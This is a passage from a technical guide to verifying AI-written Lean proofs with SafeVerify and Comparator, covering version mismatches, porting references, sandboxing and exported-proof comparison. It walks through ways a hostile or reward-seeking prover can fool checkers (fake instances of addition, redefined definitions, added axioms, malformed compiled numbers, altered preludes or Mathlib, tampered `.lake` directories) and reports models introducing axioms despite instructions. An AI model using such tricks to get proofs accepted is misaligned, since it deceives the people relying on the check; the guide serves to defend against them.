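| 4.35.0 | `Nat.instLawfulBEq` | `propext`, `Quot.sound` |
| 4.36.0 | `Std.LawfulBEqOrd.lawfulBEq` | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` |
| 4.36.0, with a higher priority for `instLawfulBEq` | `instLawfulBEq` | none |

According to Artificial Wasteland, Lean 4.36.0 no longer has the first instance, so the search goes on to the second. That instance relies on a fact about the ordering of natural numbers whose proof uses `Classical.choice`. For the last row, the site changed the priority by hand to imitate a fix that Lean's developers had proposed on 19 November.

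The theorem's statement has the same tree in all three rows, because the choice of `LawfulBEq` instance affects only the proof. Even inside a statement, the choice wouldn't change the meaning, because `LawfulBEq Nat` is a proposition and Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Rute's false instance of addition was dangerous because it supplied an operation, and two operations on the same type can give different results.

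Only the proof term and its axioms changed. A checker that permits the three standard axioms accepts the theorem under both releases. But Comparator and SafeVerify both let a judge permit fewer axioms, and one who excluded `Classical.choice` would accept this file under 4.35.0 and reject it under 4.36.0. Eight theorems on Artificial Wasteland's own pages were described as proved without `Classical.choice`, but Lean listed it among their axioms under 4.36.0. This was fixed by adding an instance of `LawfulBEq Nat` that needs no axioms at the top of each affected file. With that line, the axiom lists match the pages' descriptions under all six releases from 4.31.0 to 4.36.0.

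The explanation comes from the site's own measurements. The developers' proposed fix supports the part about instances, since its stated purpose was to shorten a search that had begun to exceed Lean's size limit, but its description doesn't mention axioms. Anyone with Elan can test the rest by saving the file as `Even.lean` and running it under both releases:

```
lean +4.35.0 Even.lean
lean +4.36.0 Even.lean
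```

Adding `#check Nat.instLawfulBEq` should produce an error under 4.36.0 if the instance no longer exists, and `#print axioms Nat.instLawfulEqOrd` should show where `Classical.choice` comes from.

The `lake check` command, introduced with Lean 4.35.0 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), rechecks a whole project and reports the axioms it uses. This report can mislead a reader who wants to know which axioms a particular theorem needs, because it also counts the axioms in Lean's core library. When Artificial Wasteland ran the command on a project whose only theorem needs no axioms, it still listed all three standard axioms. The reader has to check the theorem individually to find out which axioms it uses.

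### Checkers built for another release

The checker must also match the Lean release that made the .olean files it reads. Each file's header identifies that release, and a program from another release normally stops with the error "incompatible header". James Hanson ran into this error when he first tried Comparator in January 2026, according to the Rute thread on who uses the tool. Comparator compiled his reference file but then failed to export it.

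Hanson first suspected that his project and Comparator used different releases, but matching them didn't fix the error. Böving told him that lean4export, the separate program that writes the export, also had to match. Hanson believed he had set all three to 4.27.0-rc1, but the error persisted until he went back to 4.26.0-rc2. He found the cause later that month. Hanson (2026) explains in his own thread, *More informative 'incompatible header' error?*, that he had been using a precompiled copy of lean4export from a different release than his project. Inspecting the .olean file hadn't helped, because its version was the one he expected. Mac Malone commented that Lake normally prevents such mismatches, but Lake doesn't control a program compiled elsewhere.

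Zhu had suggested in the Rute thread that people would be more likely to use Comparator if every Lean release had a matching tagged version. The next day, 5 January, Morrison created matching tags of Comparator and lean4export for 4.27.0-rc1 and prepared a change to Lean's release process that would add them for every later release. Reservoir, Lean's package index, now lists 33 versions of Comparator. Lean-eval avoids the problem because its toolchains include the command `lake comparator`, which takes the exporter and the checker from the same release.

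Older proofs still need older checkers. *SafeVerify* keeps separate branches for several provers whose published proofs use earlier versions of Lean:

| Lean release | Proofs that the *SafeVerify* branch can check |
|---|---|
| 4.9.0 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F |
| 4.14.0 | Seed-Prover, including its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| 4.15.0 | Kimina-Prover and its preview version on miniF2F |
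| 4.20.0 | Trinity's formalization of a bound related to the ABC conjecture |

Compiling these provers' proofs under today's Lean would be the wrong way to judge the provers. A correct proof could fail because a tactic has since changed, and a defective proof could fail in a different way, as the bad DeepSeek proof did under Lean 4.15.0.

Other checking programs can also depend on the Lean release. When Sutherland was checking a proof that used Lean 4.33.1, the copy of Lean4Lean that comes with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't read the 4.33.1 core library. It stopped because it didn't recognize the constant `Decidable.intro`, part of the type that 4.35.0 rebuilt. A copy that Sutherland built with Lean 4.33.1 worked.

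### Moving a reference and its proof to a new release

A finished proof doesn't have to be ported to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. Lean archives its old releases, and the original files still prove the original statement under the release they were written for. The main reason to port a proof is to combine it with newer work, and a proof that depends on a current Mathlib will eventually have to be ported. An old release also contains an old kernel, and de Moura warns that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in it. If that is the only concern, rechecking the old proof's export with newer kernels may be enough.

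The risk in moving is that someone edits the reference and the proof together until both compile. A pass then shows that the new proof matches the new reference, and nobody has checked that the new reference still states the old theorem. Comparator can't check it, because a statement's supporting definitions may differ between releases for harmless reasons, as `Decidable` does. The safest course is to move the reference first and finish reviewing it before anyone touches the proof:

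1. Preserve the old result. Tag a commit that contains the reference, the proof, the three version files and the checker's configuration, and save the checker's output with it.
2. In a new branch without the proof, set the new Lean release and the Mathlib tag that goes with it. Run `lake update`, commit the new manifest and delete the old build files. Many people delete the manifest as well, as Gattinger (2024), in *How to lake update?*, described doing, but the old one should survive in the repository's history so that a reviewer can see which libraries moved.
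3. Compile the reference. If it fails, make the smallest change that repairs it, and have someone who understands the mathematics approve any change to a statement or definition.
4. Print the theorem and its definitions under both releases with `pp.explicit` turned on, and compare the results. Explain every difference. A renamed constant or a different proof of the same fact is harmless, but a different operation or an extra hypothesis may not be. Then look for changes in the library definitions that the statement uses, since these won't appear in the printed theorem, and repeat the tests from the original review.
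5. Fix the new reference and put it where the proof's author can't edit it. Only then repair the proof, and check it with tools that match the new release.
6. Record the old and new commits together, along with the reviewed differences and both axiom lists. If the statement's meaning has changed, give it a new revision number, because the old result no longer answers it.

Step 4 is the hardest, and tools for it are limited. In *Using leaff to verify a refactor*, Keizer (2024) tried to use Leaff to confirm that a change to a library had no unintended effects. This failed because Leaff, which reads .olean files, used Lean 4.5.0-rc1 while the library used 4.6.0-rc1. Text exports would work better for such a comparison, since each Lean release can write its own and a separate program can read both.

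When an important definition has changed, the reviewer can ask Lean to confirm that the old and new versions agree. Suppose a new Mathlib defined prime numbers differently. The reviewer could copy the old definition into a scratch file under a new name and prove the two equivalent:

```lean
def OldPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ m, m ∣ p → m = 1 ∨ m = p

theorem old_iff_new (p : ℕ) : OldPrime p ↔ p.Prime :=
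  Nat.prime_def.symm
```

This theorem turns a proof of the new twin prime statement into a proof of the old one. The copied definition still uses the new release's versions of `∣` and `≤`, so the reviewer has to decide how many levels of definitions to check. Checking one level down is probably enough for a statement about ordinary arithmetic. If a statement depends on thousands of lines outside Mathlib, it may be better to leave the result on its original release until someone needs it elsewhere.

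## Comparing compiled files with SafeVerify

Once the judge has settled the reference and its versions, SafeVerify can compare the compiled reference file with the compiled submission. It runs the contents of both through Lean's kernel, then checks that every declaration in the reference also appears in the submission.

### Who built it and who uses it

An independent researcher publishing as GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify, originally to check AI-written programs. GasStationManager (2024) had outlined the wider project in an essay, *A Proposal for Safe and Hallucination-free Coding AI*, and presented it again in a 2026 seminar talk, *Towards Safe and Hallucination-Free Coding AIs*. Under this proposal, a language model writes a program together with a Lean proof that the program meets its specification. The user then doesn't have to trust the model, but needs a checker that the model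 can't fool.

Three websites use SafeVerify. *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (GasStationManager, 2025) introduced one where a language model writes the code and proof, and SafeVerify checks them against the specification. Code with Proofs: the Arena sets coding problems that require a proof of correctness, and TheoremMarketplace offers bounties for proofs.

PutnamBench's maintainers have used SafeVerify for some entries on their leaderboard, and Google DeepMind used it for AlphaProof Nexus. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) used it to check proofs from a simple AI agent that settled eight problems listed as open in Formal Conjectures.

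### The comparison, step by step

The judge compiles each file separately and then runs SafeVerify on the results:

```
lake env lean -o target.olean target.lean
lake env lean -o submission.olean submission.lean
lake exe safe_verify target.olean submission.olean
```

The second command runs whatever metaprograms the submission contains. SafeVerify offers no protection at this stage, so the judge needs to run that command in a sandbox. The third command does the following:

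1. It looks for definitions marked `unsafe` and rejects the submission if it finds one. These definitions can use operations that get around Lean's type system.
2. It loads the reference's imports, replays the reference's own constants through the kernel, and does the same for the submission. The remaining steps use the replayed environments.
3. For each declaration in the reference, it looks for one with the same name in the submission. The two must be of the same kind, such as a theorem or a definition. The submission can contain any number of additional lemmas and definitions.
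4. It compares the two types as trees, without unfolding or computing anything. The universe parameters must match too.
5. For a definition, it also compares the bodies, unless the reference left the definition open with `sorry`.
6. It collects the axioms behind each declaration by following every constant that the proof mentions, then every constant that those mention, and so on. By default, it accepts only the three standard axioms.

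In the 2025 thread on a better checker, Rute worried about SafeVerify's last step because it uses the same code as `#print axioms`, which has had bugs. GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify runs this code only after the replay. Carneiro thought the code was correct for any environment the kernel could have built, and replay provides such an environment. He also read through SafeVerify and said it looked "pretty good", apart from its treatment of imports.

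### One reference and three submissions

Suppose the reference file contains this theorem:

```lean
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := sorry
```

The first submission proves it honestly:

```lean
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
```

`omega` is a standard tactic for integer arithmetic. The kernel accepts the proof, the two types are the same tree, and the proof uses no axioms outside the permitted three. SafeVerify prints `Finished.` and returns exit code 0.

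The second submission changes the meaning of `+`:

```lean
instance fakeAdd : Add Nat := ⟨fun a _ => 2 * a⟩
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := rfl
```

Here `n + n` means `2 * n`, so the theorem only says that `2 * n` equals itself. The proof is valid, and the replay succeeds. But the submission's tree contains `fakeAdd` where the reference has `instAddNat`, and SafeVerify reports:

```
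Found a problem in submission.olean with declaration double_eq:
theorem type mismatch
```

The original theorem is also true, but this doesn't affect the result because SafeVerify compares the statements without checking whether either is true.

The `--verbose` option prints the expected and actual types, but they may look identical here. In an early copy of the source code, GasStationManager used Lean's ordinary display for types, so both theorems would appear as `n + n = 2 * n`. Printing the types with `pp.explicit` shows the difference.

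The third submission assumes the result:

```lean
axiom shortcut (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := shortcut n
```

This time the statements match and the replay succeeds, but the last step finds `shortcut` behind the theorem:

```
Found a problem in submission.olean with declaration double_eq:
uses disallowed axioms
```

With `--verbose`, the report includes the axiom's name. If the solver had instead declared `double_eq` itself as an axiom, the message would have been `kind mismatch (expected theorem, got axiom)`. A renamed theorem produces `declaration not found in submission`. `--save` writes each declaration's result to a JSON file for automatic grading.

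### Proofs that use native_decide

SafeVerify also rejects some correct proofs of the right statement because they rely on compiled code, usually through the tactic `native_decide`. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, for example, the tactic `decide` has the kernel evaluate Lean's procedure for deciding whether two natural numbers are equal. `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This is much faster for large computations, but it leaves the kernel no explicit proof of the answer to check.

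When a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean records an axiom that the compiled code gave the right result. Older releases use one shared axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. A proof that depends on this axiom is only as reliable as Lean's compiler and the code it runs. Lean also lets an author give a function a separate implementation, which the compiled program uses instead of the function's definition, and nothing checks that the two agree. The January 2026 thread *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) gives a very short example in which the definition returns `true` and the compiled code returns `false`. `native_decide` turns this mismatch into a proof of a contradiction.

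Some early figures show how often this tactic made the difference between compiling and passing. In December 2025, Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, ran SafeVerify on AI-written solutions that compiled without `sorry`:

| Model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 31 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 6 |

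Most of the failures came from `native_decide`. Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally introduced axioms, despite instructions not to. A breakdown for Opus 4.5, which covers fewer solutions, lists 21 rejections on six benchmarks, 11 of them on miniF2F.

These counts don't measure how often the models cheated. Patel had never heard of `native_decide` and said it would have been easy to prompt the models to avoid it. Many of its uses were harmless, such as the one for the greatest common divisor above, where `decide` would probably have worked just as well.

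Problem A6 from the 1990 Putnam competition was at the other extreme. It asks for the number of pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} in which every element of each set is larger than the size of the other set. The model's whole proof was one call to `native_decide`, which checked all 1,048,576 pairs and confirmed the answer of 17,711. Patel objected that contestants aren't allowed to solve a problem by brute force. This objection is separate from the concern about trusting compiled code. SafeVerify can't enforce a ban on brute force, because the proof would pass if the kernel could evaluate the same search through `decide`.

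The error message can be confusing at first. For A6, Patel got a kernel error about an unknown declaration with `_nativeDecide` in its name. The failure seems to have occurred during replay, before SafeVerify checked axioms. If so, adding `Lean.ofReduceBool` to the permitted list would not have made the proof pass. SafeVerify's documentation suggests a separate tool, ReplaceNativeDecide, which replaces `native_decide` steps with explicit proofs. The `repair_proofs` tool that Xin and colleagues describe attempts the same repair.

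More recent systems avoid the problem by describing it in the model's prompt. In their agent's detailed prompt, Moalla and colleagues write that `native_decide` is fine for exploring a problem, but that SafeVerify will reject a final proof that depends on it.

### Imported files

SafeVerify replays only the constants in the two files it receives and accepts everything they import without rechecking it. Carneiro spotted this in May 2025, in Rute's thread on a better checker. If a submission can import a second file that its author controls, that file can contain declarations that the kernel never checked. It can also contain initialization code, which runs when the checker loads the imports.

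GasStationManager answered that the tool was for single-file submissions. The website saves the submitted text as a temporary file in a fixed Lean installation, so submissions can import only what the site provides. This works well for a coding website or a benchmark, but it doesn't help with a large AI-written development spread over dozens of modules.

Such developments soon became common. In September 2025, after an AI system called Gauss produced a long proof of the strong prime number theorem, Rute (2025) asked in *Checking large AI generated projects* how anyone should verify such a project. He thought SafeVerify was ahead of every official Lean tool, except that it seemed to handle only one file. An earlier AI-written project, Trinity's work related to the ABC conjecture, had passed SafeVerify.

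In Rute's solution, the judge runs lean4checker on every module of the project, so that the kernel rechecks all the proofs, and then uses SafeVerify to compare the main theorem and its definitions with a reference that a person has inspected. Carneiro explained that checking the modules one at a time is enough because each check establishes that a module is correct if its imports are. Together, the checks cover the whole project, down to libraries that someone has already verified.

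The combination closes the gap for proofs but needs care with definitions. SafeVerify has to compare each reference file with its counterpart in the project. In the early source code, it looks for a declaration only in the submitted file, so it would count a theorem as missing if the project proves it in another module and the submitted file only imports it. Both checks would also miss an altered copy of Mathlib like the one in the previous section.

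SafeVerify's documentation still says that it doesn't replay imports and that doing so requires modifying the script. Moalla and colleagues likewise treat imported modules as trusted. Their system accepts one source file per problem and compiles it against read-only libraries, so the limitation doesn't matter much there.

### A malformed number in a compiled file

Hanson's January 2026 thread was mainly about a more serious problem. He had written a file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem and passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify. Its axiom listing showed only `propext`.

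While it compiled, the file created an object that Lean treated as a natural number but that no legitimate computation could have produced. The kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, and it produced contradictory results when comparing this object with an ordinary number, which made any theorem provable. The .olean file preserved the malformed number, so SafeVerify loaded it too.

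Comparator rejected the same file. It first writes the submission out as text and reads it back in. This turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof no longer worked.

Hanson pointed out that someone could in principle have used this to collect bounties on TheoremMarketplace. Vadim Fomin, who runs the site, replied that it was using play money because he hadn't been confident the system was robust.

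GasStationManager published a fix less than six hours after Hanson's report. SafeVerify was always supposed to reject `unsafe` definitions, and Hanson's file used one to create the bad number. But the tool checked for them after the replay, which skips such definitions, so it never found any. It now checks before the replay and catches Hanson's file.

Until then, the tool was also meant to reject definitions marked `partial`, which need not terminate. The reason goes back to the tool's original use. In the earlier thread, Niels Voss had described a student who has to write a program that finds a prime larger than *n*. The student proves that a suitable function exists, then supplies a `partial` definition of the right type that loops forever. This trick can't help with a proof in pure mathematics, and authors of custom tactics have good reasons to use `partial`, so GasStationManager made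 the check optional, under the flag `--disallow-partial`.

The ban on `unsafe` has a similar drawback, since a tactic can use unsafe code internally and still produce a valid proof. GasStationManager kept the ban because SafeVerify cannot distinguish a sound proof term from a corrupted one like Hanson's.

Böving argued that the fix didn't solve the underlying problem. Lean loads a .olean file by copying its bytes into memory and following its pointers without checking where they lead. He expected that a skilled enough attacker could build a file whose expressions point to the wrong places, even without a malformed number. As another example of misplaced trust, he noted that when the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal, it relies on the hash code stored with each one, a number computed from the expression's contents. In his view, the only consistent defence is not to load .olean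 files from an untrusted source.

GasStationManager agreed Comparator's approach was safer, but thought the kernel was partly at fault because its built-in arithmetic for natural numbers should be robust. Böving answered that the kernel is fast because it assumes Lean's own constructors built every object it receives. Checking this at every step would be impractical, so a separate tool has to guarantee it when the input might be malicious.

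Böving's argument is stronger. The judge can't avoid the problem by compiling the source personally, because the submission's code runs during compilation and can influence the resulting .olean file. Vlad Tsyrklevich, another participant, wondered why anyone outside the AI companies should care, and was more worried about malicious Lean code attacking his own computer. The risk seems small for a benchmark whose solvers have nothing to gain from attacking the checker's memory. The risk is harder to justify for a public bounty, or for training a model that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof.

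### Running it today

Moalla and colleagues give a recent example of running SafeVerify safely. They compile the reference in isolation and keep the result where the prover can't reach it. They take only the source file from the agent's workspace and compile it in a fresh sandbox without network access. SafeVerify then compares the two compiled files in a separate, trusted project. If validation takes too long, the system rejects the proof and lets the model try again.

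They chose SafeVerify over Comparator because Comparator's sandbox didn't work on their computing system and because SafeVerify can accept a disproof without a second reference file. To disprove a theorem `foo`, the solver proves a theorem called `foo.disproof` that negates the entire original statement. Allowing disproofs also turned out to be a good way to find mistakes in reference statements. Their agent disproved the Formal Conjectures version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was missing a hypothesis.

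SafeVerify remains usable, but it doesn't have the regular releases of an official Lean tool. In August 2025, its Reservoir page listed only one numbered version, 0.1.0, released on 4 August for Lean 4.20.1. That version predates the fix for Hanson's file, so a judge should build the current code from the repository. Other copies may also be out of date. For example, the documentation in Mistral AI's copy still describes the old behaviour of always rejecting `partial` definitions.

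Moalla and colleagues built the tool for four Lean releases, from 4.26.0 to 4.29.1, so the code kept working on releases well after the one listed on Reservoir. On a newer release, first running a few known cases, such as the three submissions to `double_eq`, would show whether the tool still accepts and rejects the right ones. *OEIS Open* plans to use Comparator in future versions of its benchmark.

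## Comparing exported proofs with Comparator

Comparator does the same job as SafeVerify without loading the submission's .olean file. A separate program exports the compiled submission as text, and Comparator reads only that text. Comparator also compares every definition the statement depends on, including those in imported libraries, which SafeVerify accepts without comparing.

Henrik Böving developed Comparator at the Lean FRO. According to Lean's documentation, it was originally meant to support the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) competitions, whose organizers wanted a trustworthy way to check language models' Lean proofs on the contest website Kaggle. The competitions offer prize money, so the checker has to withstand entrants who cheat.

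In October 2025, Böving explained the design in Rute's thread on the new verifier. The judge trusts the reference file and assumes that the submission is "arbitrarily evil". Böving accepted slow steps that only a very paranoid user would need.

Comparator now comes in two forms. The original is a standalone program that needs lean4export, which writes the exported proof as text, and landrun, a Linux sandbox that restricts which files a program can change. The newer form is the command `lake comparator`, which comes with Lean and is documented in the Lean Language Reference's *Lake*. It uses the exporter from the same Lean release and a different sandbox, bubblewrap. The newest standalone version on Reservoir dates from October 2026 and is for Lean 4.35.0. The Lake command already works with that release and is easier to set up, so the standalone versions are mainly useful for older proofs.

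### From source code to a verdict

The standalone tool checks a submission in six steps:

1. Lake compiles the reference file in a sandbox.
2. In another sandbox, lean4export converts the resulting .olean file to text.
3. Comparator repeats both steps for the submission.
4. It parses the two texts and compares the theorem statements, together with every constant they depend on.
5. It checks that the submitted proofs use only axioms from a permitted list.
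6. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel, including the library code that the proof relies on.

The separate export protects against the corrupt .olean files that Böving warned about in the discussion of SafeVerify. Such a file could take control of lean4export, which loads it, but lean4export can only send text to Comparator, and that text must still describe a valid proof of the right statement to pass. If Comparator loaded the file itself, an attacker might be able to make it print that it had accepted the proof.

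The kernel runs inside Comparator's own process. According to the tool's documentation, this is safe because the worst an attacker can do at this point is exploit a kernel bug to get a bad proof accepted, and that would also work if the kernel ran in a separate process. This seems right, since Comparator has by then rebuilt every term from text. The kernel therefore receives properly formed objects, which its fast arithmetic requires to be reliable.

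The sandbox and export are unnecessary for the reference, which the judge already trusts. In Böving's 2025 description, the verifier loaded the compiled reference directly. The current tool sandboxes and exports both files in case there is an attack the developers have missed. Excluding these safeguards, the checking logic was 176 lines long in October 2025, short enough for a sceptic to read.

### Comparing the statement and its definitions

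The fourth step, slightly simplified, works like this:

```
for each name in theorem_names:
    R = reference[name]
    S = submission[name]
    reject if S is missing
    reject if R and S differ in type or universe parameters
    add every constant in R's type to the queue

add the constants with special meaning to the kernel

while the queue is not empty:
    take a constant c from the queue
    skip c if already checked
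    if c is a definition hole:
        reject if its type, universe parameters or safety level differ
        add every constant in its type
    otherwise:
        reject if reference[c] and submission[c] differ at all
        add every constant in c's type and body
```

The first loop compares the theorems' expression trees. As Böving confirmed to Joseph Myers, this comparison is syntactic, so Comparator doesn't unfold definitions to make two statements agree. The second loop compares the definitions of all constants that those trees use, directly or indirectly, so it also finds a change to a helper function three levels down.

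The queue starts from the reference's statement, so it never includes lemmas or libraries that only the proof uses. Solvers can therefore add as much of their own code as they like.

Some constants enter the queue even if the statement doesn't mention them. The kernel recognizes certain constants by name and handles them with built-in code. For example, it adds ordinary numerals directly without unfolding `Nat.add`. This is safe only if `Nat.add` really is addition. A submission could replace Lean's prelude, the file that introduces the most basic definitions, with a version in which `Nat.add` returns its first argument. These two theorems would then both pass the kernel:

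```lean
theorem first (m n : Nat) : Nat.add m n = m := rfl
theorem second : Nat.add 2 3 = 5 := rfl
```

The kernel proves the first theorem by unfolding the altered definition and the second with its built-in arithmetic. Applying the first theorem to 2 and 3 gives `Nat.add 2 3 = 2`. Together with the second theorem, this implies that 2 equals 5, so every statement has a proof, including one about graphs that never mentions addition.

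Myers asked about hostile preludes in October 2025. Böving replied that Comparator would detect a change to any part of the prelude that the reference used, but that a solver could in principle alter a part it didn't use. He thought this attack unlikely and suggested running a second kernel as a remedy. Comparator now prevents the attack by always comparing the definitions that the kernel treats specially, so both files have to import the default prelude.

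### A complete run

Suppose the author wants a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The reference file, `Challenge.lean`, contains this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := sorry
```

The solver sends `Solution.lean`, which repeats the definition and the statement and supplies a proof:

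```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The proof writes *m* as *a* + *a* and *n* as *b* + *b*, then uses *a* + *b* as the required half of *m* + *n*.

The project's `lakefile.toml` has to declare both files as libraries:

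```toml
name = "evens"

[[lean_lib]]
name = "Challenge"

[[lean_lib]]
name = "Solution"
```

In Rute's thread on who uses Comparator, James Hanson reported that his first attempt to use it failed with the error ``unknown target `Challenge` ``. Böving replied with a small working project whose lakefile contains these two declarations.

The configuration file, `comparator.json`, tells Comparator what to check:

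```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["even_add"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

"Module" here means a Lean file. The author has to list every theorem that matters, since Comparator doesn't compare an unlisted theorem unless a listed statement depends on it. Two optional settings add definition holes and extra kernels.

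The project also needs a `lean-toolchain` file and a manifest. The judge then runs one command in the project's folder:

```
lake comparator
```

For this submission, the exit code is 0, so Comparator accepted it. Code 1 means a rejection, and code 2 means that the check couldn't run. An automatic grader should distinguish codes 1 and 2, because a failure to run, such as one caused by a missing sandbox, gives no information about the proof. With `--json`, the command prints a report with the result of each step and the configuration it used. This report is worth publishing when announcing a pass, because a pass means little without the list of theorems and axioms.

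During the run, Lean warns that the reference uses `sorry`, which is expected. A later line in the standalone tool's log that Hanson posted lists the theorem and the three permitted axioms as the constants to export. An early version had trouble with very small projects like this one. In December 2025, Jason Gross reported on the Lean chat server that the kernel gave an unknown constant error for `Eq` when `Quot.sound` was involved. Böving suspected the replay code, which in such a small project could reach `Quot.sound` before anything else had brought in `Eq`.

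Comparator Live lets users try Comparator without installing it. Ecosyste.ms' *comparator-live* (2026), an entry in an index of open-source projects, describes it as an online playground modelled on Lean's own web editor. The Lean developers created its repository on 3 June 2026. The playground is convenient for a quick check or for showing someone a result, but the user also has to trust the server.

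### Where bad submissions fail

Now suppose a dishonest solver adds a false instance of addition:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

instance fakeAdd : Add Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => 0⟩

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The sum `m + n` is now always 0, so the proof only has to show that 0 is even. The file compiles and lean4export writes it out normally. Comparator rejects it with exit code 1 in the first loop of the comparison because the type of `even_add` contains `fakeAdd` where the reference has `instAddNat`.

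Another solver leaves addition alone and redefines `IsEven`:

```lean
def IsEven (_ : Nat) : Prop := True

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := trivial
```

This time the two theorems have identical types, so the submission passes the first loop. Comparator rejects it in the second loop, where it takes `IsEven` from the queue and finds that the two definitions have different bodies.

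Both files would have passed the axiom check and the replay.

### What a pass assumes

A pass is only as good as the conditions under which the judge ran the tool. The Lake documentation lists seven requirements:

| Requirement | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The judge trusts everything the reference imports | The proof matches a statement that means something else |
| The judge trusts the lakefile, the manifest and the libraries they require | The reference and the submission share an altered library |
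| The project has no existing `.lake` directory | Lake uses compiled files or settings that hostile code left there |
| Bubblewrap is available on a Linux machine | Comparator can't run safely |
| The user running it has no administrator rights | Code that escapes the sandbox controls the whole machine |
| The kernels don't all accept the same unsound proof | Comparator accepts a false theorem |
| The submission doesn't exploit an unknown flaw in other software or hardware | Hostile code gets around the sandbox or changes the verdict |

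The second requirement is still necessary even though Lake now evaluates the project's configuration inside the sandbox. The sandbox protects the machine from a hostile lakefile, but the lakefile can still give both files the same altered copy of Mathlib.

The configuration file needs the same care. Lake treats the current folder as the solver's project and reads `comparator.json` from it by default. A judge who runs the command in a folder received from the solver could therefore use the solver's list of permitted axioms. If that list includes `sorryAx`, Comparator will accept a proof that consists of `sorry`. The `--config` option selects another file, but the solver's folder may also contain an altered reference. The judge should therefore still start from a clean checkout.

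The `.lake` directory is dangerous even when the lakefile and the manifest are correct. It can contain `package-overrides.json`, which redirects a library to another source and takes precedence over the manifest. Lake also skips recompiling a file when its records indicate that nothing has changed. A hostile directory could contain a compiled reference whose statement differs from the one in `Challenge.lean`, along with records that make it look up to date, and inspecting `Challenge.lean` would not reveal the change.

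### The sandbox

The two forms of Comparator restrict the submission's code differently. With landrun, the code can read the entire file system while it compiles, but can write only to the project's `.lake` directory and to `/dev`, the Linux device directory. Bubblewrap also confines writes to `.lake`, but hides the user's home directories, so the code can't read private files or passwords stored there. Lake allows network access only while it fetches libraries, and the compilation, the export and any additional checkers run without network access.

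Landrun also had a vulnerability that its users had to work around. The documented command for the standalone tool starts Comparator through a system service that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. According to the documentation, Linux 7.1 should fix the problem. A judge running the standalone tool on an older kernel should copy the whole command, even though the shorter version works on honest submissions.

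If the sandbox fails, the submission could alter the reference, the checker or the record of earlier results, which can be much worse than one wrong verdict. The option `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` removes the sandbox entirely. This makes Comparator usable on a Mac or Windows machine, but gives the submission's code all of the user's permissions. The Lake documentation describes the result as untrustworthy and reserves the option for experts who isolate the code in some other way.

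A judge can also avoid compiling the submission on the checking machine, because `lake comparator` accepts an existing export of either file through the options `--challenge-from-export` and `--solution-from-export`. Someone could compile the submission on a virtual machine or, if the proof is huge, ask someone with a large computer to compile it.

Comparator doesn't check that an export came from the source file beside it. Anyone can supply the submission's export, because even one that doesn't match its source must contain a valid proof of the right theorem to pass. But the reference's export determines which theorem that is, so the judge should generate it personally from the reviewed file. Otherwise, someone else could change the theorem to one they can prove.

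### The rule against compiling the submission first

Boris Alexeev hesitated to use Comparator because users of the standalone tool must not compile the submission beforehand, and he compiles his proofs repeatedly as he writes them. Comparator would have been an improvement over his existing methods, which were checking by hand or using his own script, which he described as easy to exploit.

Jason Rute thought Alexeev should use Comparator even if he broke the rule. It would still check the statement, the axioms and the proof, and Rute thought it would still be the best checker available for Lean.

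Chris Henson didn't see the difficulty, because the author could delete the `.lake` directory or run the check in a fresh copy of the repository, as automatic testing services already do. Böving confirmed that the rule guards against code that changes files such as the reference, though he could think of more sophisticated attacks.

Of Henson's two suggestions, making a fresh copy from a trusted repository protects more than deleting `.lake`. Deleting `.lake` removes old compiled files and redirected libraries, but it doesn't restore a reference file that hostile code has edited. A fresh copy solves both problems. Neither helps if the code has altered the Lean installation itself, which is outside the project. A fresh copy is enough for an author like Alexeev, who has no reason to attack his own computer, but a judge who pays out a bounty should use a new virtual machine or container.

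The current Lake documentation replaces the old rule with a requirement that the project have no `.lake` directory. The new rule is easier to follow and closer to Henson's proposal. It covers less, but the separate requirement to trust the reference still excludes an edited file.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom released in September 2026, uses two Docker containers for each attempt, one for proving and one for checking. The containers are isolated environments on the same computer, and neither has network access. In the first, the model has full control of a command line and can compile its proof any number of times. The second has an untouched copy of Lean and runs Comparator. Only the submission's Lean source passes from the first container to the second.

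This arrangement solves Alexeev's problem, because anything that the model's code does during development stays in the first container. Adamczewski and Bloom list six kinds of attack and the defence against each:

| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| The model alters its own copy of Mathlib, Lean or the statement | Only the Lean source leaves its container |
| The submission runs hostile code as it compiles | Comparator limits the code's access to files and reaches its verdict outside the sandbox |
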